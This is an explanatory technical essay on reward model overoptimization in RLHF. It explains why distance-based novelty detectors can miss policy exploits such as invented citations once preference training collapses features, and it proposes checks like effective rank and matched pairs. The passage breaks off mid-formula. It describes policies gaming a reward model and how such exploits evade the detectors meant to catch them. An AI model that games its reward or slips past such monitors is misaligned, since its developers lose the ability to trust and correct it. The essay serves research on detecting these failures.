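# Feature collapse in reward models and what distance-based novelty detectors miss

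## What a novelty detector for a reward model has to do

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response, usually a language model's answer to a prompt, by how well people are likely to rate it. Developers use one because human judgement is slow and costly. They collect a limited number of judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second network to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This second network, called the policy, is the language model that users eventually talk to. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

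As a policy trains against a reward model, it begins to produce responses unlike any the reward model learned from. Some of these responses, called exploits, get high scores although they are worse by the standard the reward model is meant to approximate. This is a well-known weakness of the method. One safeguard is a novelty detector, which flags responses unlike a set of familiar ones so that developers know not to rely on their scores.

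### Where the score comes from

The usual starting point is a pretrained language model. It reads the prompt and the response and turns them, layer by layer, into vectors of numbers. On top of the last layer the developers put a single linear layer with one output. Write h(x) for the vector that enters this layer, the features of response x; the score is then

r(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant.

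The training data are pairs. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, puts the probability that the preferred response wins at σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic or sigmoid function. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

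loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the model gives it an 88 percent chance of winning and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. A score of 3.1 therefore means nothing on its own, and a developer can't tell from it whether the reward model had any basis for it.

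### How the score and the quality part ways

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. The other common method is reinforcement learning, typically with Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers track how far either method has moved the policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

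Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization against a reward model proceeds. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose for a while and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance.

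Ordinary noise does not explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Hard selection on the score then selects partly for noise, so the true reward still rises, but by less than the score suggests. Since the gold reward dropped, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks those assumptions or some other effect is at work. A natural explanation is that the errors are small for responses like the training pairs and possibly large elsewhere. Optimization then moves the policy towards responses where the errors are large and positive. These responses are often mundane. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text.

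The usual way to restrain the policy is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalized policy earned no more gold reward than an unpenalized one, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. A more basic limit is that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy's behaviour has changed in ways that matter. A policy can diverge a lot through changes that affect neither the reward model's score nor the gold reward, and a well-aimed change that adds little divergence can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL divergence also describes the policy as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which responses are novel.

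More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold gain that a reward model could deliver grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by about 40 percent over that range while M grows five-hundredfold. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They advise developers to let the divergence budget grow only as the logarithm of M.

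Their proof uses a simplified setting in which every response has its own independent quality. If a response appears in no comparison, the best estimate from the data is that it is exactly average, so there is no expected gain from choosing it. Real reward models do better because they generalize from the responses in the comparisons to similar ones. A novelty detector has to judge how far that generalization reaches.

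### What an alarm should mean

The detector has to flag responses that lie outside the region where developers have checked the reward model. Developers check it by holding back some labelled pairs and counting how often it picks the response that the rater picked. The resulting figure holds for pairs like those. For a standard reward model built on Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues report 73.6 percent agreement on held-out pairs from a helpfulness dataset that it had trained on, and 57.6 percent on HelpSteer, a dataset from outside its training. Nobody would have guessed the second figure from the first alone, though some of the gap may be because HelpSteer is harder.

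A novelty detector can fairly be expected to catch exploits that differ from everything in the familiar set. An alarm means that the score lacks support, and that a person should look or training should pause. The response may still be good, since a policy that has really improved also writes things it never wrote before. A score can also be wrong without raising an alarm. Raters often favour detailed answers, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead of detail. A padded answer may then get an inflated score while closely resembling familiar responses, and no measure of distance will find it.

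### Measuring distance from the familiar

The standard method comes from image classification, where *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced it for deep classifiers. The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around the class average, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and it scores a new image by its distance to the nearest average. The assumption is partly justified because Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance lead to the same formula for class probabilities as the softmax layer at the end of an ordinary classifier. A reward model has no classes, so the adapted method uses a single cloud.

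The developer first chooses a layer. The default is the last one, whose output feeds the score, but the choice can make a large difference. Lee and colleagues tested a classifier of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) on pictures of house numbers, with the threshold set so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. Distance in the last layer alone caught 54.5 percent of the house numbers, while ODIN, an earlier method that uses the classifier's output confidence, caught 86.6 percent. Combining distances from all layers raised the distance method's rate to 91.5 percent. Slightly adjusting the input image while using only the last layer raised it to 92.3 percent, and using both changes raised it to 96.4 percent.

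A novelty detector also needs a reference set, the responses that count as familiar. These can be the preference data or the policy's outputs before optimization. The two are nearly the same in Gao and colleagues' set-up, because the labelled pairs came from the policy itself. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on Anthropic's preference pairs but used the policy's outputs before reinforcement learning as the reference set. A detector built this way measures how far a response departs from the starting policy. If the aim is to know where the reward model is accurate, a better reference set is responses on which someone has measured its accuracy.

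From the reference set the developer computes the mean feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ).

The inverse matrix rescales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A response 5 units from the mean along either feature has the same Euclidean distance, but D² is (5/10)² = 0.25 along the first, which is unremarkable, and (5/1)² = 25 along the second.

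Real feature spaces are much larger, which makes the inverse harder to compute reliably. A vector of 4,096 numbers, an ordinary width for a model of 7 billion parameters, has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer than 4,097 reference responses the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which adds a small constant to the diagonal. This sets a minimum variance in every direction, so where the reference set hardly varies, the developer's choice of constant determines how heavily a deviation counts.

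### Setting the threshold

If the reference features are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, and the threshold can come from a table. With two features, 1 percent of familiar responses exceed 9.21, so the response with D² = 25 is flagged and the one with 0.25 is not. Miao and colleagues use this test, flagging a response when its probability under the chi-squared distribution falls below 0.01. They track the flagged share of the policy's outputs during training to gauge how much exploitation is occurring.

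In high dimensions the test is sensitive to small errors. With 4,096 features, the average D² of a familiar response is 4,096 and the 1 percent threshold is about 4,310, only 5 percent higher. If the covariance estimate is slightly too small, a large share of familiar responses will exceed the threshold. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. Miao and colleagues satisfy it partly by keeping only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, formally tested a classifier's features for normality, and the features of every class failed. It is safer to set aside some reference responses, compute their distances, and put the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of those distances.

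Sun and colleagues went further and dropped the cloud altogether. Their detector scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th closest member of the reference set:

r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖,

where z(x) is the scaled vector and z₍k₎ its k-th nearest neighbour. There is no covariance matrix to invert. With k = 50, the setting they used for CIFAR-10, one stray reference image cannot make its surroundings look familiar. Averaged over five sets of novel images, and again with 95 percent of familiar images passing, the nearest-neighbour rule let through 29.2 percent of the novel ones and Mahalanobis distance 37.9 percent. The average hides a good deal. On house numbers Mahalanobis distance was far better (9.2 percent let through against 28.0), and on photographs of places far worse (83.5 against 47.8). Neither is the right choice for every kind of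 novelty.

Unusual members of the reference set can inflate a percentile threshold. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) used the 50th nearest neighbour and the 99th percentile on several image collections. The threshold was 1.78 for a set of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, against 0.47 for a uniform set of tissue images. Moving to the 98th percentile cut the error rate on the rocks from 52.5 to 27.9 percent.

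Those last figures are FPR95, the usual measure for detectors. It is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95 percent of the novel ones, so lower is better. The percentages above from Lee and Sun and their colleagues instead fix the share of familiar inputs that pass and count novel ones, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Calculating FPR95 also requires examples of novel inputs, which a developer setting a threshold in advance may not have. Even a good FPR95 can mean many false alarms. Suppose one response in a thousand is a novel exploit and FPR95 is 10 percent. Among 100,000 responses, the detector catches 95 of the 100 exploits and also flags 9,990 ordinary responses.

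### Distance in which features?

Both distances depend on a response only through its features h(x). If an exploit and an ordinary response have the same features, any distance computed from h(x) will be the same for both, and no threshold can separate them. These features are not a neutral description of the text, because reward training usually adjusts the whole network, including the layers that produce h(x), to predict which response a rater will prefer.

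Work on image classifiers suggests that a distance-based novelty detector for a reward model may miss some new inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The training task hadn't required the features that separate dogs from cats. *Domain Feature Collapse* gives a theoretical argument that training on one narrow kind of data discards the features that mark the data as that kind. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) attributes the loss of features to the training loss, which supplies no gradient to preserve a feature that carries no information about the label. In the resulting feature collapse, inputs that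 differ in some respect end up with the same or nearly the same features. Whether a novelty detector works for a reward model therefore depends first on which features it uses to measure distance and how training has changed them.

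## Why distance misses what training removed

Two responses with identical features h(x) get the same distance, and they also get the same score from any other function of h(x), even a large neural network trained to recognize exploits. More reference data or a different threshold may change whether the detector flags them, but it will still flag both or neither.

Two responses are unlikely to have exactly the same features in a network with thousands of them, but their features may lie only a small distance ε apart. If the features are not scaled to length 1, the responses' distances to their k-th nearest neighbours then differ by at most ε. Their Mahalanobis distances can differ by more, up to ε/√v, where v is the variance of the reference set of familiar responses in the direction where it varies least. With v = 0.0001, a difference of 0.01 in the features can change the Mahalanobis distance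 by 1. Mahalanobis distance can therefore recover a difference that training has shrunk, as long as familiar responses vary even less in that direction.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) credit the observation of feature collapse to two earlier groups and show why it matters for uncertainty. If the true labels could be anything outside the region covered by the training data, a model gets the best worst-case result by keeping its own prediction inside that region and giving every label equal probability outside it. This requires estimating how likely an input is to lie inside the region, which the model can't do from collapsed features.

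A better output layer doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clusters, and the network mapped familiar and novel points close together. They then replaced its last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. The network's predictions stayed confident far from the data, especially near the novel points, because those points weren't far away in its hidden space. Their full method also constrains the hidden layers.

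Some collapse is desirable. Liu and colleagues point out that a useful distance between two sentences reflects their meaning, not how many characters differ. A reward model that treated every change of punctuation as a new kind of response would generalize badly. Collapse is harmful when it removes a difference that separates an exploit from a good response.

### What the preference loss leaves alone

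Write x⁺ for the preferred response in a pair, x⁻ for the rejected one, and p for the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice. The gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights is

∂loss/∂w = −(1 − p)(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)).

Each training step moves w along the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and by less as the model grows more confident in the right answer. Anything the responses have in common cancels. Both answer the same prompt, so most information about the topic cancels, as does the language of the reply. If one model wrote both responses, its habits of style largely cancel too. A feature that never varies in the data cancels in every pair. A feature that varies independently of the raters' choices does produce gradients, but they point in opposite directions in different pairs and roughly average out.

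The layers below the head receive a gradient of −(1 − p)w for the preferred response and (1 − p)w for the rejected one. Both gradients lie along w, so the loss directly pushes the features along only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A feature that no gradient preserves will still remain unless something removes it. The obvious cause is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step, so weights that the loss doesn't support shrink toward zero. Another cause is interference, because all features pass through the same layers and a change that sharpens one feature can damage others.

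### A theorem about complete loss

Yang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a classifier trained on one kind of image keeps no information about that kind. They divide an image x into a part x_y, which determines its class y, and a part x_d, which determines its domain, such as being an X-ray. They assume that the two parts are statistically independent. The features z have to be a fixed function of the image and to keep everything needed to predict the class. Finally, they assume full compression, meaning that training minimizes

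I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in describing another, and β sets the weight of prediction relative to compactness. They conclude that I(x_d; z) = 0.

The argument comes down to counting bits. Every z that suffices to predict the class has the same I(z; y), so only the first term matters when comparing them. Because z is a fixed function of x, the first term equals H(z), the number of bits needed to describe z. Independence then gives

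H(z) ≥ H(y) + I(x_d; z).

Each bit that the features z hold about the domain adds at least one bit to the information they must carry, without improving the prediction. With two equally common classes, z needs 1 bit, or 2 if it also records which of two equally common microscopes took the picture. Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with Barney, a purple cartoon character that such a model might classify as a dinosaur because colour never helped it tell its training classes apart.

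Both main assumptions are strong. Independence fails in a broad collection such as ImageNet, whose classes span many kinds of photograph, so features that identify the kind of photograph also help predict the class. Full compression is also an idealization. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with many spare parameters and little regularization may keep more information than the task requires.

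The theorem also does not prove what happens on novel inputs, because it measures information over the training distribution, where every image is, say, an X-ray. On the training data, a network that outputs the class for an X-ray and a special code for anything else does exactly as well as a network that ignores the domain, and it is just as compact. So the theorem shows that training never rewards such a code, but not that a photograph of a street must get the same features as an X-ray.

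For partial loss, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess one quantity from another. Take the question of whether an input is novel, and suppose half of the inputs are. If the features hold I bits about the answer, the error rate e of any detector satisfies

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I.

If the features hold 0.1 bit of information about x_d, every detector is wrong at least 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 0.5 bit, the minimum error rate is 11 percent. If a detector does well, the features must hold the information, but a detector may do badly because it uses the information poorly. Yang and colleagues concede this, and they never measured I(x_d; z) directly.

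### The geometry of partial loss

*Beyond the Class Subspace* replaces bits with directions in the feature space, which makes partial loss easier to picture. In its simplest case, which is linear, each input is x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation unrelated to y. The features are z = Ax for a learned matrix A, and training minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the variation in s is also uncorrelated across directions, any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without improving the prediction, so training removes it. As a result, shifting an input at right angles to a hardly changes its features.

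The preference loss is the same logistic loss applied to the difference between two responses, so the calculation also applies to a linear reward model. The loss depends on A and the head's weights w only through the vector Aᵀw, and the matrix with the smallest norm that yields a given vector has rank one. In this idealized model, the features of every response would lie on one line, at a point determined by the response's score, so they would contain no other information about the response.

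Real networks lose less than that, and the amount varies widely. *Beyond the Class Subspace* divides the variance of an image network's features into variance between classes and variance within them. With C classes, the between-class part fills at most C − 1 directions, so a network that removes the within-class part uses very few directions. Within-class variance was 0.9 percent of the total in a network trained on images of colon tissue and 2 percent in one trained on photographs of food. It was 77 percent for photographs of garbage and 90 percent for rocks. The paper attributes these differences to the diversity of the images in each class. When one class contains very different pictures, the network can't erase their differences without losing cues it needs.

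Training time may matter as much. The sets that kept the most within-class variation (rocks, garbage and yoga poses) were also the smallest, with 1,245 to 2,310 training images against at least 14,625 in each of the others. Every network made 300 passes over its data in batches of 256, so the colon tissue network took about 55,000 steps and the rocks network about 1,500. The published settings were a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. If the learning rate averaged half its starting value, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about a millionth of its original size in 55,000 steps, but only to about 70 percent in 1,500. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the yoga network took about as many as the garbage network, yet its features varied along far fewer directions.

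Even the heavily compressed networks kept some information about novelty. In 28 of 30 runs across the six image sets with severe compression, pictures from a foreign domain had more energy outside the main class directions than familiar pictures did. A distance can use this difference only if it is large enough. Ordinary Euclidean distance, the basis of the nearest-neighbour rule, is dominated by the directions where familiar inputs vary a lot. Suppose familiar and novel features look alike in those directions, and both have an average squared length of at most τ² in all the remaining ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* derives a bound showing that the distributions of nearest-neighbour scores for familiar and novel inputs can then barely differ, with the remaining directions contributing at most 4τ².

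Mahalanobis distance should do better because it divides by the variance, which enlarges deviations in directions where the reference set varies little. But shrinkage with a constant of λ caps the contribution of these directions at their squared deviation divided by λ, however small their variance. The paper presents these bounds as a diagnosis of why detectors fail, not as sharp estimates, and they become uninformative when novel inputs also differ in the high-variance directions.

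### From image classifiers to reward models

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so applying it to reward models is an inference. A reward model's pretraining required it to represent a great deal about text, and preference training is usually short. For example, in a run of 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would keep 99.8 percent of its size. Weight decay can't erase a feature in such a run, so interference between features is the more likely cause.

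Starting from pretrained weights is not enough to prevent feature collapse, since the image networks above were pretrained on ImageNet. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also reports that as DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on broad, unlabeled data, was fine-tuned, its features occupied fewer directions and detection errors tended to rise. Yang and colleagues attribute the same pattern to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. But these encoders were trained for 75 or more passes over narrow data, whereas a reward model is typically trained for one or a few.

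A classifier with six classes needs up to five directions to separate them, while a reward model's head needs only one, so the preference loss preserves even less of the feature space. But preference data usually cover many topics, unlike X-rays, which form a single domain. The features that stay constant across preference data are likely to be narrower, such as a habit shared by the models that wrote the responses, or the absence of a trick that no policy has yet discovered.

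### An exploit made of invented citations

For example, raters might like answers that look well sourced, so the reward model learns to reward that look. Before optimization, the policy rarely invented citations, so the preference pairs contain almost no examples of invented ones, and training gave the reward model no reason to penalize them. During optimization, the policy then learns to make up references because they make an answer look well sourced.

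In this example, three uncorrelated features describe each response. Feature a measures how well sourced the response looks, and b measures its length. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set. Feature c measures invented citations and has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The exploit has a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 1. Its value of a is unremarkable, since about 7 percent of reference responses score at least as high, but its value of c is 10 standard deviations above the mean.

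If training has removed c, the detector can use only a and b, and the exploit's squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.5² = 2.25. This is well below the 1 percent threshold for two features, 9.21, so the detector does not flag the exploit. An honest answer with real references and the same a and b would get the same distance. With all three features, the squared distance is 2.25 + (1/0.1)² = 102.25, which is above the threshold of 11.34, so the detector flags the exploit.

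Now suppose training keeps c but multiplies it by 0.01. The exploit's value falls to 0.01 and the reference set's standard deviation falls to 0.001. The ratio is still 10, so c still contributes 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But if shrinkage adds 0.01 to the variance, the variance rises from 0.000001 to 0.010001, and c contributes only about 0.01.

| Features available | Shrinkage | Squared distance | 1% threshold | Alarm |
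|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | none | 2.25 | 9.21 | no |
| a, b and c | none | 102.25 | 11.34 | yes |
| a, b and c | 0.01 | 52.23 | 11.34 | yes |
| a, b and 0.01 × c | none | 102.25 | 11.34 | yes |
| a, b and 0.01 × c | 0.01 | 2.24 | 11.34 | no |

With shrinkage of 0.01, the alarm is lost once c falls below about 0.3 of its original scale, well before the feature vanishes. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't divide by the variance, so a feature scaled by 0.01 adds at most 0.01 to the exploit's distance from any familiar response.

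A developer who left out shrinkage would keep the 100 but often couldn't reliably invert the covariance matrix. Numerical precision also sets a limit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If c is mixed into activations of that size, rounding errors of up to 0.004 can hide variation with a standard deviation of 0.001.

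### A high reward leaves some trace

Collapse can't hide everything, because the features that feed the head have to carry the reward itself. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a response's reward exceeds the reference average. Since the reward is linear in h,

z = w · (h(x) − μ) / √(wᵀΣw).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the squared dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths. Applied to Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(−1/2)(h(x) − μ), it gives

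(w · (h(x) − μ))² ≤ (wᵀΣw) · D²(x), and therefore D²(x) ≥ z².

A response whose reward is 4 standard deviations above average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least 16, whatever else training has removed. In the citations example, if the reward is a, then z = 1.5 and the lower bound is 2.25, which is exactly the squared distance left when c is gone. If a reward model's features collapsed onto a single line, every response would be at its lower bound, and its Mahalanobis distance would equal |z|.

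The bound is guaranteed only when the distance is computed from the features that enter the head, using the same mean and covariance that define z. It may not hold for features from an earlier layer or a separate network. Shrinkage lowers the minimum to z² divided by 1 + λ‖w‖²/(wᵀΣw). Nearest-neighbour distance has a similar minimum. If a response's reward exceeds that of every reference response by at least g, its distance to each of them is at least g/‖w‖. Scaling the features to length 1 before measuring distance removes that minimum, because a longer feature vector in a familiar direction can then raise the reward without increasing the distance.

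In a space with many features, the guarantee is often of little use because a familiar response's distance adds up ordinary variation in every direction, and that total is large and noisy. With 128 features, the average squared distance is 128 and the 1 percent threshold is about 168. Suppose an exploit has a reward 6 standard deviations above average but is otherwise typical. Under a Gaussian distribution, fewer than one familiar response in 500 million would have so high a reward. The reward direction contributes 36 to the exploit's squared distance and the other 127 directions contribute about 127, for a total of 163, just under the threshold. The 127 is an average, so some such exploits would exceed the threshold, but nearly two thirds would fall below it.

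With 4,096 features, the threshold is about 4,310, and such an exploit's expected squared distance would reach it only if the reward were nearly 15 standard deviations above average. The required deviation grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of features. Deviations in other directions are diluted in the same way. If the three features of the citations example sat among 4,093 ordinary ones, the exploit's expected squared distance would be about 4,195 even with c fully intact, and the detector would usually miss it. A detector's failure to flag an exploit therefore doesn't prove that the features have collapsed.

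A threshold on the reward itself would avoid the dilution, but it would flag every large improvement, and the optimization is meant to produce improvements.

### Missing familiar features and new ones

Detectors built on learned features still catch many novel inputs. The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022 for image recognition, holds that they respond mostly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones.

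We can think of each feature as a unit that becomes active when some pattern is present and stays near zero otherwise. A picture of an unknown animal contains few of the patterns that the network learned for its own classes, so the activations are small and the classifier's scores are low. The picture stands out because familiar patterns are missing, so a familiar object half hidden behind a wall can also cause a false alarm. A strange object next to a fully visible familiar one can go unnoticed.

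The same reasoning suggests that exploits are hard to detect by distance. Exploits score highly, so they tend to have many familiar signs of quality. The answer with invented citations looks well sourced and is of ordinary length. It has every feature of a good answer, plus something a good answer doesn't have.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, find a similar weakness in anomaly detection for images, where a standard method is to measure distance between a pretrained encoder's features. They call a feature novel if the encoder doesn't represent it meaningfully, and they argue that detectors consistently miss anomalies made of such features. Networks can also be too invariant, mapping an unfamiliar input onto features they already have. For example, when rockets are the normal class, pictures of aeroplanes are close to them in feature space and get anomaly scores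 that are too low.

Their remedy is to look for the new feature in the input itself. They use a type of network that reduces to a single linear map for each input, and they compare this map with the input. The novelty score rises when the two point in different directions, because part of the input then had no effect on the features. Adding this score to the usual distance score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40 percent on difficult benchmarks. Across eight benchmarks, the combined method ranked an anomaly above a normal image 95.3 percent of the time on average, against 93.8 percent for the strongest earlier method. This gain is modest, the method requires this type of network, and the tests used only images.

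Of those benchmarks, MVTec most resembles the citations case because it consists of images of industrial products with small defects, so almost everything in an anomalous image is familiar. The combined method reached 89.3 percent there. PatchCore, which compares local patches of an image with stored ones, reached 99.1 percent, although its average over all eight benchmarks was only 72.1. A scratch takes up much of a small patch, so the familiar surface doesn't outweigh it. Examining an answer piece by piece might similarly help a detector catch an invented reference, though the image results can't show that it would.

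Similarity to familiar inputs is also a problem in itself. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake novel categories for similar known ones with high confidence. An exploit made by changing one aspect of a good response would pose much the same problem.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes the attenuation hypothesis to explain why detectors react only to familiar features. A classifier computes its score for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. Many of the weights are close to zero, since a feature that identifies one class is often irrelevant to another. These small weights help to distinguish known classes, but they also suppress unexpected activity that could have revealed an unknown input. Under this hypothesis, the features still contain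 that information, but it is lost when they are multiplied by the weights.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with one ImageNet class. The average class score was 8.96 for images that belonged to the class and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it, too small a gap to separate them reliably. The researchers then joined the raw features to the weighted ones, measured how closely the result matched the average for the class, and multiplied this by the rescaled class score. The combined figure was 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. Removing either the raw or the weighted features reduced performance. The researchers also dispute that novel inputs reliably produce weaker activations. Some studies found shorter feature vectors for unknown images, and others found longer ones.

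For a reward model, attenuation is the more hopeful possibility. If the head gives invented citations a weight of zero but h still contains c, a distance computed from h depends on c even though the score doesn't. If the layers below the head have discarded c, neither the distance nor the score depends on it. The evidence from ImageNet doesn't settle which case is more likely for a reward model. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature had a high weight for at least one of the 1,000 classes, so training favored keeping all of them. A reward model has only one output, so when that output doesn't use c, preference training doesn't favor keeping it. If c survives in h, that is because pretraining put it there and preference training was too short, or its updates too small, to remove it.

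## Checking a reward model for lost features

Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual test of a reward model, can't reveal feature collapse, because a feature that never helped predict the raters' choices can vanish without lowering accuracy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into the preference information lost when the features merge responses that people would have ranked differently, and the extent to which the raters' pooled preferences don't fit any single score. Neither part includes differences between responses that didn't affect anyone's ranking.

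*ECHO* (2026) documents a more drastic case in language models trained directly on preference pairs. The final hidden states of preferred and rejected responses shifted together, which the ranking loss barely penalizes. The models' writing collapsed while their ranking accuracy stayed high. Across runs, higher accuracy went with worse ratings from an outside judge (a correlation of −0.78).

Developers therefore have to examine the features directly. They can measure how many directions the features use, how far the features move when one attribute of a response changes, and whether a simple classifier can recognize that attribute from the features. Each check should be run on the same responses for both the reward model and its base model, the exact network that reward training started from. Otherwise, a feature that seems lost may be one the base model never had.

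### Effective rank and participation ratio

The cheapest check needs no labels. The developer runs a few thousand responses through both models, takes the features at the layer and token where the detector will measure distance, and computes the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction. With pᵢ as the share of the total variance in direction i, two formulas turn the eigenvalues into a count of directions:

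effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Both measures equal the number of features when every direction has the same variance, and 1 when all the variance lies along one line. The participation ratio depends more on the largest eigenvalues.

For example, suppose a base model has four features with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their shares of the total variance are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum inside the exponential is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280, so the effective rank is e^1.280 = 3.60. The participation ratio is 100/30 = 3.33. If the variances after reward training are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the effective rank falls to 2.03 and the participation ratio to 100/65.5 = 1.53.

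For comparison, *Beyond the Class Subspace* measured an effective rank of 5.2 in the colon tissue network, which has 2,048 features. The effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes in all six of its severely compressed image sets, and about 62 times the number of classes on the rock photographs.

Effective-rank figures for reward models are rare. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective rank of 46.9 for a model that judges edited images and was trained on the ranking loss alone. A version with the same architecture that was also trained to write explanations of the scores reached 91.8 on the same images. The paper gives no figure for the network before training, so it is unclear whether the ranking loss removed directions or training on explanations added some. It also reports an effective rank of 78.7 for a version trained on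 plain captions, but the entropy published beside it, 4.10, corresponds to an effective rank of about 60.

Two models' figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of responses, because n responses give at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The figures can also differ because some software applies the formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. That would change the 2.03 in the example above to 3.3.

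The result of a check also depends on which tokens' features are measured. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) further trained two finished reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful response was labeled as better. The angles between the features of different responses shrank at the last token, whose features the head uses to compute the reward. They shrank much less when features were averaged over all tokens, by at most 8.5 degrees in the final layer of the Llama-based model. A developer who averages over tokens could therefore miss most of a collapse.

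The main limitation of geometry is that it can look similar after very different changes in what a model has learned. In the same experiment, a control set of pairs compressed the features just as much as the harmful pairs did, but only the harmful pairs made the models prefer harmful responses.

Effective rank can also fall when no feature is lost. If four directions have equal variance and training stretches one of them tenfold, the effective rank drops from 4 to 1.18. A crucial feature that rarely varies can also disappear with little change in effective rank. In the citations example, removing the feature that marks invented citations lowers the effective rank only from 2.06 to 2.00. The covariance describes variation around the mean, so a shift shared by all responses, as in *ECHO*, leaves both measures unchanged. A large drop in effective rank is therefore a reason to look further,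 but crucial features may be missing even when the drop is small.

### Matched pairs

To learn about a particular attribute, a developer can write pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute, such as an answer with a true citation and the same answer with a false one. For pair i, let δᵢ be the features of the second response minus those of the first. Let δ̄ be the average of these differences and u the vector of length 1 that points the same way. The useful quantity is

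s = ‖δ̄‖ / √(uᵀΣu),

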